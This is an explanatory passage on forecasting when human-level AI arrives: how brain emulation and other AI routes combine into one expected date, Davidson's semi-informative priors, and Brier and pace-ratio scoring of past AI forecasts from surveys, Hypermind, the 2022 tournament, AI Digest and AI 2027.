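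Researchers have made some progress on individual circuits. In September 2026, a team led by Columbia University published the wiring of a part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain that learns to predict incoming sensory signals. The team combined the wiring with other measurements to explain how this learning works. Januszewski and Jain, whose group contributed, call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. It covers one kind of learning in a small part of the brain, but it shows that a static map, combined with other data, can help explain change.

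Schons expects the first brain emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they probably won't inherit any one person's memories or professional skills. To count as human-level AI, they would have to be able to learn a job at a useful speed. At the pace of the 2024 human-scale simulation, one year of training would take 120 years.

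## How several routes combine into one expected date

Human-level AI needs only one method that works. If engineers could emulate a human brain in 2070 but another kind of AI reached human level in 2050, human-level AI would arrive in 2050. Adding a route to a forecast therefore brings the expected date forward or leaves it unchanged, unless the new route takes people or money from the others.

Within a single route, the latest date counts, not the earliest, because every part has to work. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book on emulation, reports that Hanson thinks emulation requires fast, cheap computers and brain scanners, as well as detailed models of brain cells. Emulation arrives when the last of these is ready. A comment on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* also recommends using the latest date if a system has to meet every requirement.

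The two rules give very different answers. If each of Hanson's three technologies has an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2060, all three will be ready by then with a probability of 12.5%. If they were three separate routes to human-level AI, at least one would have succeeded with a probability of 87.5%. (Cotra's six anchors call for neither rule, because they are competing guesses about a single requirement.)

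### Adding yearly chances

The yearly chance of arrival is the probability that something arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If it stays the same every year, the median wait is

median years = 0.69 ÷ yearly chance

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A yearly chance of 1% gives a median of 69 years.

Suppose emulation has a 1% chance of arriving each year, other AI has a 3% chance, and the two are independent. The chance that neither arrives in a given year is 0.99 × 0.97 = 96.03%, so the chance that at least one does is 3.97%. That is almost exactly the sum of the two chances, 4%, so a forecaster can add the chances when they are small. The chance that emulation arrives first is its share of the sum, 1 ÷ 4 = 25%.

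The table keeps emulation at 1% a year and tries three invented rates for other AI.

| Yearly chance of other AI | Median for other AI alone | Median with both routes | Emulation comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 277 years | 55 years | 80% |
| 3% | 23 years | 17 years | 25% |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 6.3 years | 9% |

Emulation brings the median forward by 222 years in the top row, about six years in the middle row and about eight months in the bottom row. If each route's chance of success per year is constant, adding emulation shortens the wait by a percentage equal to the probability that emulation comes first. Someone who expects other AI within a decade can therefore almost ignore emulation, while someone who expects other AI to take centuries should base the forecast mainly on emulation.

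Competition for resources can reverse the benefit. If funding emulation lowered the yearly chance of other AI from 10% to 8%, the total including emulation would be 9%, and the median would rise from 6.9 years to 7.7. Emulation is such a small field that this effect must be tiny today.

### How much a constant chance distorts

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson argued against assuming that human-level AI has a constant chance of appearing each year, without warning. If it will take two centuries on average, that assumption gives it a 1-in-200 chance of appearing next year. He thinks this is too high because innovation mostly consists of many small steps, so a field that is only halfway there after decades of work is unlikely to finish in the next five years. At the extreme, a two-century project would take two centuries, give or take 10%.

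Much of the benefit of a second route comes from uncertainty about when each will succeed. Suppose two independent routes each have a median of 100 years. If each route's chance of success is constant from year to year, the median time until at least one succeeds is 50 years, because either might succeed early. If each is certain to take between 90 and 110 years, the second route saves only a few years.

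A constant yearly chance fits emulation poorly, since nobody has recorded a whole mammalian brain or emulated even a worm. Suppose emulation can't arrive for 20 years and has a 1.4% yearly chance after that, which keeps its median at 69 years. If other AI has a 3% yearly chance, emulation's probability of coming first falls from 25% to about 18%, and it brings the joint median forward by one year instead of six. If other AI has a 10% yearly chance, emulation comes first less than 2% of the time and doesn't change the joint median.

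### Hanson's case for emulation first

Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, expects companies to make brain emulations cheaply "within perhaps a century", after which emulations will replace people in most jobs. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he says that whether emulations arrive before other AI matters more to his argument than the century estimate. He expects other AI to take several centuries at past rates of progress, so emulations would come first even if they took much longer than a century.

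His conclusion follows from those rates. If emulation has a median of 100 years and other AI a median of 300, their yearly chances of arriving are about 0.69% and 0.23%. Emulation then comes first 75% of the time, and the median wait for whichever comes first is 75 years.

Hanson also has a reason that doesn't depend on survey answers. When he bet with Joshua Fox on which kind of AI would dominate first, he argued that rebuilding a complex system from scratch takes a great deal of work when an existing one, such as a city, language or legal code, already contains centuries of detailed adaptation. The human mind is among the most intricate systems we know, and the economy is adapted to its quirks, so he expected machines that copied the mind wholesale to have a strong advantage.

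This is a good argument against writing a mind by hand, but training gives developers another way to capture much of that detail. Language models learn from text and code in which people have recorded languages, laws and working methods, so nobody has to map neurons. The models miss some of what a brain contains, but that matters only if the missing parts are needed to do people's work.

The bet with Fox was at even odds, for whatever $3,000 in stock-market funds had become by the time it was settled. If each route's chance of arriving is the same every year, even odds mean that the two routes are equally likely to arrive in any given year. Hanson later made a similar bet with Matthew Barnett. Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance. If they are right and the yearly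 chances are constant, other AI is about 32 times as likely as emulation to arrive in any given year.

### The 2026 case against it

A 2026 memo on emulation and AI safety concludes that emulation is very unlikely to arrive before AGI. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and broadly agrees with Schons that a human emulation will take until the late 2040s even if things go well.

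Suppose other AI has a median arrival time of 7.5 years, while emulation is impossible for 20 years and then has a 3% chance of arriving each year. Other AI has an 84% probability of arriving during those 20 years. If it doesn't, it is still three times as likely as emulation to arrive in each later year. These rates imply that emulation comes first about 4% of the time.

With the same assumptions about emulation but a median of 69 years for other AI, emulation comes first 61% of the time. Hanson and the memo's author can therefore reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing much about neuroscience. Their main disagreement is over how fast other AI is advancing.

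On that question, the evidence favours the memo, since language processing has progressed much faster than Hanson's rate implied. Recent trends don't establish when other forms of AGI will arrive, but progress towards them would have to slow a lot for emulation to have a good chance of arriving first. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that in 2024 Hanson still expected emulations to come before other cheap AGI.

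### A yearly chance from a run of failures

Forecasters can also estimate the yearly chance of building AGI from how long people have tried and failed. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) considered what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they knew how much time, labour and computing had gone into AI since 1956, and that nobody had built AGI, but not how good AI systems were. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more money.

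He adapted a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for events whose chance is unknown. Laplace's rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success. Applied to AI research, with each year as one attempt, it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years of 1956, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance p. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is

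yearly chance = 1 ÷ (1/p + n)

If p is 1/300, the chance after 64 failed years, up to 2020, is 1 ÷ (300 + 64), or about 0.27%.

The choice of p matters most, and Davidson looked for it in the history of other projects.

| Comparison | First-year chance it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
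| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

He considers the top row the most relevant. His 11 examples of successful projects took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out failed projects, and the cautious figure is meant to correct for this. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and favours a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

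Sixty-four years without AGI narrow that range only a little. The last column below, calculated from his formula, gives the probability that someone with each starting belief would have assigned to no AGI by 2020.

| First-year chance | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 | No AGI from 1956 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 61% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 82% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 94% |

The absence of AGI by 2020 should not have surprised someone who started from 1/100 or 1/1,000. Six more years without AGI would lower the central estimate only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, and halving the original 1 in 300 would take 300 years of failure. A sceptic therefore can't cite the long wait as strong evidence that AGI is far off. In this framework, a very low chance for the next few decades requires starting from the view, in 1956, that the project would take many centuries.

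Counting years also treats 1960 and 2020 as equally good attempts, although far more people and computing power went into AI research in 2020. Davidson therefore tried versions in which each attempt is a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, or in the computing used to develop the largest systems. Because both were growing quickly, more attempts fit into the years up to 2036. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he used research work and 15% when he used computing. Combining several versions, he estimated an 8% chance by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

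A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual explanation of Davidson's report, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial" and that the framework is useless without one. Davidson can partly answer this. Counting trials in months instead of years hardly changes the forecast, because he lowers the first-trial chance to match. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimated chance of human-level AI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8% if the first-trial chance is 1/300, but from 8.9% to 12% if it is 1/100.

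A bigger limitation is that the rule ignores what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities of AGI too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. In 2026 it probably makes them too low, because AI can now do many tasks it couldn't do then.

The calendar-year version gives only a slight reason to favour emulation if its failed years are counted too. The version puts the yearly chance of other AI at 0.27%. If serious work on emulation began with the 2008 roadmap and its first-year chance was also 1/300, its yearly chance after 18 failed years is 1 in 318, or 0.31%. Emulation then has a 54% chance of coming first. A forecaster who ignored emulation's failed years could easily end up agreeing with Hanson, because 0.27% is almost the same as the slowest rate in the first table, which made emulation a strong favourite. To favour either route clearly,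 a forecaster needs evidence about how the work is going.

### When one route speeds up another

Adding the routes' yearly chances of success assumes that the routes are independent, but they aren't, because cheaper computing helps both routes. If each has a 50% chance of success by 2060 and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. If they would succeed or fail together, the chance is only 50%, the same as for one route alone.

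Research on one route can also help the other. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* argues that modelling the brain's components will probably teach engineers how to design AGI before they can copy a brain exactly. Work on emulation could therefore bring human-level AI sooner while making emulation less likely to come first. For example, if emulation research raised the yearly chance of other AI from 3% to 4% while the chance of emulation stayed at 1%, the joint median would fall from 17 years to 14, and emulation's probability of coming first would fall from 25% to 20%.

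Hanson doubts that the help would be large. In *Researcher Returns Diminish* he compares studying brain circuits to learning to program by reading someone else's tangled code, and he expects much less than a doubling of the pace. The record since 1958 partly supports him. The 2026 memo lists 20 major innovations in machine learning and classifies only two as drawing heavily on neuroscience, the neural network itself and the convolutional networks used for images. A language model helped compile the list, and some of the classifications are debatable. Still, most recent advances, including the transformer design behind today's language models, owe little to brain research.

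A finished emulation would have a much larger effect on other AI. Hanson estimates that three centuries of progress at past rates correspond to about twenty doublings of the world economy. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an economy of emulations that doubled every month would complete them in ten months instead of 150 years. Critics expected an even faster change, imagining that a million top researchers, each running at a million times human speed, would finish three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second.

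Hanson replied that such a team would cost as much as a trillion emulations running at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford it. He added that, where economists have measured it, research progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. That relationship alone would lengthen the tenth of a second to only about eight hours, so his reply depends mainly on the cost. The dispute is about what happens after emulation, when human-level AI would already have arrived.

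AGI would also need time to produce a human emulation. The memo estimates that even if AGI existed tomorrow, an emulation would take at least about another year. AGI could trace neurons and design experiments very quickly, but it would still have to wait for physical processes. Laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, preparing brain tissue takes several weeks, and a team would want to test the whole process on a mouse before destroying a human brain. The memo's most optimistic total is six months, which assumes that everything works the first time and that about $10 billion is available for equipment. These calculations are rough, but they make it seem unlikely that emulation could follow AGI within days.

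Only AI below human level, such as better neuron-tracing software, can bring forward the date of human-level AI. If such tools tripled the yearly chances of both routes, from 1% to 3% for emulation and from 3% to 9% for other AI, the joint median would fall from 17 years to about six, but emulation would still come first 25% of the time. Emulation would come first more often only if the tools helped neuroscience more than they helped AI research, which is unlikely while so much of the neuroscience is done by hand on tissue.

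### Brain-inspired designs, evolution and better researchers

An AI that uses the brain's principles without copying any particular brain needs only part of what emulation needs. Its designers could skip most of the wiring that stores one person's memories and replace parts they didn't understand with ordinary machine learning. If intelligence depends mainly on those principles, this route should succeed before emulation. If it depends on an enormous amount of detail, as Hanson believes, partial knowledge would help little and emulation would still come first. Brain-inspired AI also shares so much research with both main routes that adding a fully independent probability for it would count some progress twice.

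Engineers could also try to evolve intelligence in a simulation. This route needs little understanding of the brain but an enormous amount of computing. Cotra's central estimate was about 10^41 operations, a thousand times her estimate for the long-horizon neural network. If computing grew 3.6-fold a year from the 10^23 operations used for GPT-3 in 2020, it would reach 10^41 around 2052, but such growth may not last that long. Simulating the environments in which animals evolved could require far more computing. Re-running evolution is therefore mostly a fallback in case all the methods that need less computing fail, and it hardly affects forecasts for the next two decades.

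Enhanced human researchers, such as people whose parents selected embryos for intelligence, would affect the expected date by raising the yearly chances of the other routes, but only after they had grown up and trained. Suppose that from 25 years from now they have the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. With the square-root relationship, progress becomes about 1.4 times as fast. If other AI has a 3% yearly chance, its median stays at 23 years, because that is before the new researchers start work. If the yearly chance is 0.25%, the median falls from 277 years to about 203.

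## Scoring forecasts against what happened

People who forecast human-level AI have also made predictions a few years ahead about test scores, company revenues and particular feats, and the dates for many of these have now passed. Grace and colleagues noted in their report on the 2016 survey of AI researchers that respondents expected AI to reach many of the survey's milestones within a decade, so later events would show how reliable their forecasts were.

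### Two kinds of score

The Brier score is for forecasts stated as probabilities. For each event, take the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square it, and then average the squares. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to one event, which happens, and a 30% chance to another, which doesn't:

Brier score = ((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) ÷ 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065

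If both events had gone the other way, the score would have been 0.565. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33. Lower scores are better, but easy questions also produce low scores. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance to each of twenty unlikely events, none of which happens, scores 0.0025. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of another forecast of the same events.

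The pace ratio is for forecasts of a quantity, such as a test score:

pace ratio = (level reached − starting level) ÷ (level forecast − starting level)

Suppose a system scores 40 and forecasters expect it to score 60 a year later. If it reaches 55, the ratio of actual to expected progress is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. If the starting score turns out to have been 45, the ratio falls to 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67, although the forecast and the result are the same.

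### The milestones of the 2016 survey

The 2016 survey included 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and winning the World Series of Poker. Respondents gave the number of years until each would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, checked the median answers six and a half years later. Outsiders can't see what a lab could do if it tried, so he counted only what AI systems had publicly done. Because a lab might need a year to do a feasible task, he scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years.

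He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. By his estimate, the experts had expected about nine. He then scored their forecasts against altered versions of the same forecasts.

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
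| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.26 (0.27 in his detailed results) |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

Levermore takes this as slight evidence that the experts' forecasts are useful, and it suggests that they had the overall pace about right. It is less clear whether they knew which tasks would come first. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the experts had stated, so a task with a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10%. That rule and his list of milestones are enough to reconstruct the score.

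| Probability scored | Milestones | Reached | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The total is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21. More than 70% of the total comes from the six milestones in the first row that AI reached early. Five of those involve language or code: transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering two kinds of open question, and explaining moves in a computer game.

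Giving all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which amounts to expecting nine, would have scored 0.22, so the experts' opinions about individual tasks barely improved their score. Those opinions did contain some information, because shuffling the dates made the score worse. But Levermore shuffled them only once and got 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27, so his result exaggerates how much the experts knew. He worries that his rounding treats them unfairly, but drawing a straight line between their stated dates also gives about 0.22.

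The score is sensitive to individual judgements too. Scott Alexander, who graded the same list for Asterisk three months later, agreed with Levermore on every milestone except one. He thought AI could now write a good high school history essay. Changing that verdict raises the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, as much as dividing every wait by 1.2 does.

### Forecasting the past

AI Impacts repeated the questions in summer 2022, and this time the forecasts were poor. By Alexander's count, AI reached nine milestones earlier than the median respondent expected and none later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

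Some milestones had been met before the survey began. An AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, and all three people who judged the milestones agreed that it played well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 respondents predicted that AI would reach that level in 2027. They also predicted that AI would write simple Python programs in 2025, though it had done so in 2021.

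Respondents may have assumed that a question about the future couldn't be about something that already existed. That can't be the whole explanation, because they did no better on milestones that were just about to fall. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed, and the judges ruled that it met five more of them. The median forecasts for those five had been four, five, five, nine and ten years. (Stricter judges might not have accepted that the first ChatGPT answered factual questions better than an expert, and would have found smaller errors.)

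Alexander suspects that people pick a length of time that sounds right for a hard but solvable problem, whatever year it is. If so, the 2016 group did well partly because its usual answer happened to fit the next few years. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, half the shift expected if respondents had given the same number of years again. The two groups came from the same conferences but were mostly different people, since only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016.

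### Four benchmarks on Hypermind

In August 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group offered prizes on the forecasting platform Hypermind for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first results came after ten months.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
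| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy (classifying images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to rise by 5.8 points, but it rose by 43.4, a pace ratio of 7.5. They had expected a score of about 52% in 2025, which AI nearly reached three years early. The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Robustness, the only safety-related measure of the four, was also the only one that improved more slowly than forecast.

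The ratio of 7.5 is partly an accident of timing. A team published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline, and the forecast would have looked much better if the team had published a day later. But the forecasters would still have been wrong about the following years.

The forecasters may have put in little effort, since the average prize was about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide an interval they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid a respected team of forecasters about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026, with no such limit. That team thought scores had only about a one in four chance of exceeding 50% even by then. Steinhardt himself had expected slower progress than the Hypermind crowd.

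He later compared forecasts from several sources over the years up to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that his own predictions and the Metaculus crowd's were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's forecasts underestimated progress the most.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they had four stages of discussion and incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, FRI could score 38 of the 172 questions.

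The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
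| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

When a result lands exactly on a forecaster's median, the forecaster had given a 50% chance to a result at least that high. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities for results at least as high as the actual ones should average about 50%, and both groups were far below that. But there were only four questions, and they weren't independent, because the same new models raised the scores on all of them. The results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

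The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured 10,000. So the errors on AI don't come from a general habit of expecting too little from technology. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

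This helps explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

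The overall result is therefore a poor guide to anyone's skill at forecasting AI. Predicting no change works well for forecasting nuclear proliferation over three years, but it would have failed completely on MATH.

### A survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI, with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compared the 421 responses with what happened. In the table, revenue is annualised (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve), and the last column gives the pace ratio.

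| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
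| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

The crowd did well on benchmarks. Two forecasts were almost exactly right, and the other three missed, some too high and some too low. The low ratio for SWE-bench depends on the starting point. OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the record from 55% to 71.7%, and the organisers added the new figure only some weeks after the survey opened. The ratio is 0.78 when measured from 55%.

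The FrontierMath forecast was also less accurate than it looks. While people were still answering, o3 raised that record too, from 2% to 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high. The combined figure of 40% was right because the two errors roughly cancelled.

Fewer than two in five respondents also gave 80% intervals, which should contain the true value 80% of the time. The intervals did so 70% to 87% of the time on the five benchmarks, which is respectable, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

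The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities are. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for those medians is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) ÷ 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% for all three. Most of the penalty comes from the weapons category, where respondents doubted that AI could give non-experts much help.

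The benchmark results don't show that forecasters in general had learned from their earlier mistakes, because these forecasters were volunteers whom AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. Similar people might also have forecast progress on MATH well in 2021 if someone had asked them.

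### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario, AI 2027, is unusually easy to check because it contains dated predictions for many quantities. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. AI agents had been impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in practice, as the scenario had predicted. The main qualitative error was overstating the leading company's lead over its competitors, which the scenario put at three to nine months and the 2026 review estimates at zero to two.

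The 65% is an average across categories of prediction, which gives 58% to 66% depending on the method. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75% to 84%. The forecasters averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, and they didn't want one well-predicted input to dominate a measure of AI's abilities. That is a sensible reason, but the verdict still depends in good part on choices the forecasters made after the results were in.

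The choice of data matters just as much. The scenario predicted that agents would go from 72% on SWE-bench Verified to 85% by mid-2025. The scenario's team counted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 74.5%, a pace ratio of 2.5 ÷ 13 = 0.19. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), credited the same model with 80% in August, which gives a ratio of 0.62. It also noted that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% at the end of September and called the prediction "remarkably close". It is defensible to call the prediction close or to say that progress was slower than predicted, because 82% is near 85% but the 10-point gain is only about three quarters of the predicted 13 points.

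For METR's 80% time horizon, it is unclear what the forecast was, because the graph the authors originally published contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace shown in a corrected graph drawn from the model they were using at the time.

The strangest ratio is the 17% for uplift, which here covers AI software research as a whole and not only coding. One of the graders explained in the comments on Second Thoughts that it was so low mainly because the group had changed its mind about the level of uplift, not about how fast it was rising. To use invented numbers, suppose the forecast put uplift at 1.3 in early 2025 and 1.6 a year later, but it reached only 1.35. The pace ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or 17%. If later evidence shows that uplift was only 1.1 at the start, the ratio becomes 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 50%.

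This is roughly what happened. When the scenario came out, METR had not yet published its finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In early 2026, the authors' estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. For this reason, the AI Futures Project says the grade is arguably too harsh. The grade does understate the speed of progress, but it correctly shows that the world was behind the scenario's schedule.

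In August 2026, the group graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, and uses 75% to convert the ratio into a date. The list of predictions had changed, so the rise from 65% doesn't show that AI progress sped up. The group had dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench with its very low ratio, and the predictions for late-2025 computing power. It had also split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal models.

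They were pleased with the scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", but less pleased with its account of the middle of the year. As far as they can tell, China has not merged its AI projects and given them priority for computing power, both of which the scenario predicted for mid-2026.

### Results from 2026

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and far too low on revenue. In January 2026, she made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by December. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%, so she expected AI to manage roughly five of the ten. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) includes her scoring as of 13 August.

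| Subject | Task with an 80% chance | Task with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film: not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game: not done |
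| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: disputed |

She judges, without calculating it, that AI is reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, and she hasn't settled several of the predictions. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. She thinks this fulfils the spirit of her last prediction, but critics told her that AI still can't explain its results well enough to write the paper. Her decision on that prediction will change her final Brier score by 0.06. She also relied heavily on two AI models for the scoring, and they disagreed about how to score the birthday party.

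Her revenue forecast may prove too low again. In January, she predicted in Planned Obsolescence that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined revenue of $110 billion in December 2026. By July, Wiblin thought OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course to pass $200 billion.

Other checks made in 2026 are harder to quantify. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. Because half of these predictions have no verdict yet, the scorecard provides little evidence about the essay's central claim.

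### Errors by subject

Forecasters have underestimated progress in mathematics more often than in any other area. In 2016, the median researcher expected AI to take 50 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. In 2022, the median answer was 2037. If any of the open questions that AI settled this year meets that standard, the first estimate was about forty years too late and the second more than ten. Mathematics scores also tend to jump, as they did on MATH in 2022 and on FrontierMath with o3, so a forecast that extends the recent trend can fail within weeks. Forecasters have also underestimated progress in language, though to a lesser extent. AI managed some language tasks on the 2016 list earlier than predicted and scored higher than expected on MMLU and QuALITY.

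The errors for games and robots went in the opposite direction. AI missed four of the seven milestones that Levermore scored at 50%: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. He concludes that progress was slower than expected in game playing and robotics. But the evidence on robotics is thin, because laundry was the only physical task with a median date before 2023. The researchers gave ten years for running a five-kilometre race and for assembling any Lego set. None of the benchmarks in the later contests involved a robot.

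Revenue grew faster than almost everyone predicted, though an outdated starting value made the AI Digest respondents' forecasts look worse than they were. The survey's starting value of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value, so the old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest comes from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8-fold. AI 2027 did better, predicting $18 billion for OpenAI alone against an actual figure of about $20 billion.

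Public attention to AI is the one thing that people close to the field have repeatedly overestimated. It had the lowest ratio in the AI Digest survey, and the AI Futures Project calls it the biggest error in its own scenario. Part of the error comes from the measure, which is the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem. Someone can worry a lot about AI and still worry more about prices. The AI Futures Project thinks AI has become much more prominent in the past year even though this share has not changed, and wonders whether it should have chosen a different measure.

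## What short-run accuracy says about long-run forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI until such a system exists, so forecasters can only be judged on their other predictions. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who is good at forecasting next year's test scores may be bad at forecasting a vaguer event decades away. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

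An early result can still be evidence about a distant date. How much it counts depends on what each competing view predicted beforehand.

### When an early result is evidence

Suppose a forecaster has 70% confidence in a slow view of AI progress and 30% in a fast one. On the slow view, AI has a 5% chance of reaching some milestone within three years. On the fast view, it has a 50% chance. The overall chance is then

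0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.035 + 0.15 = 0.185

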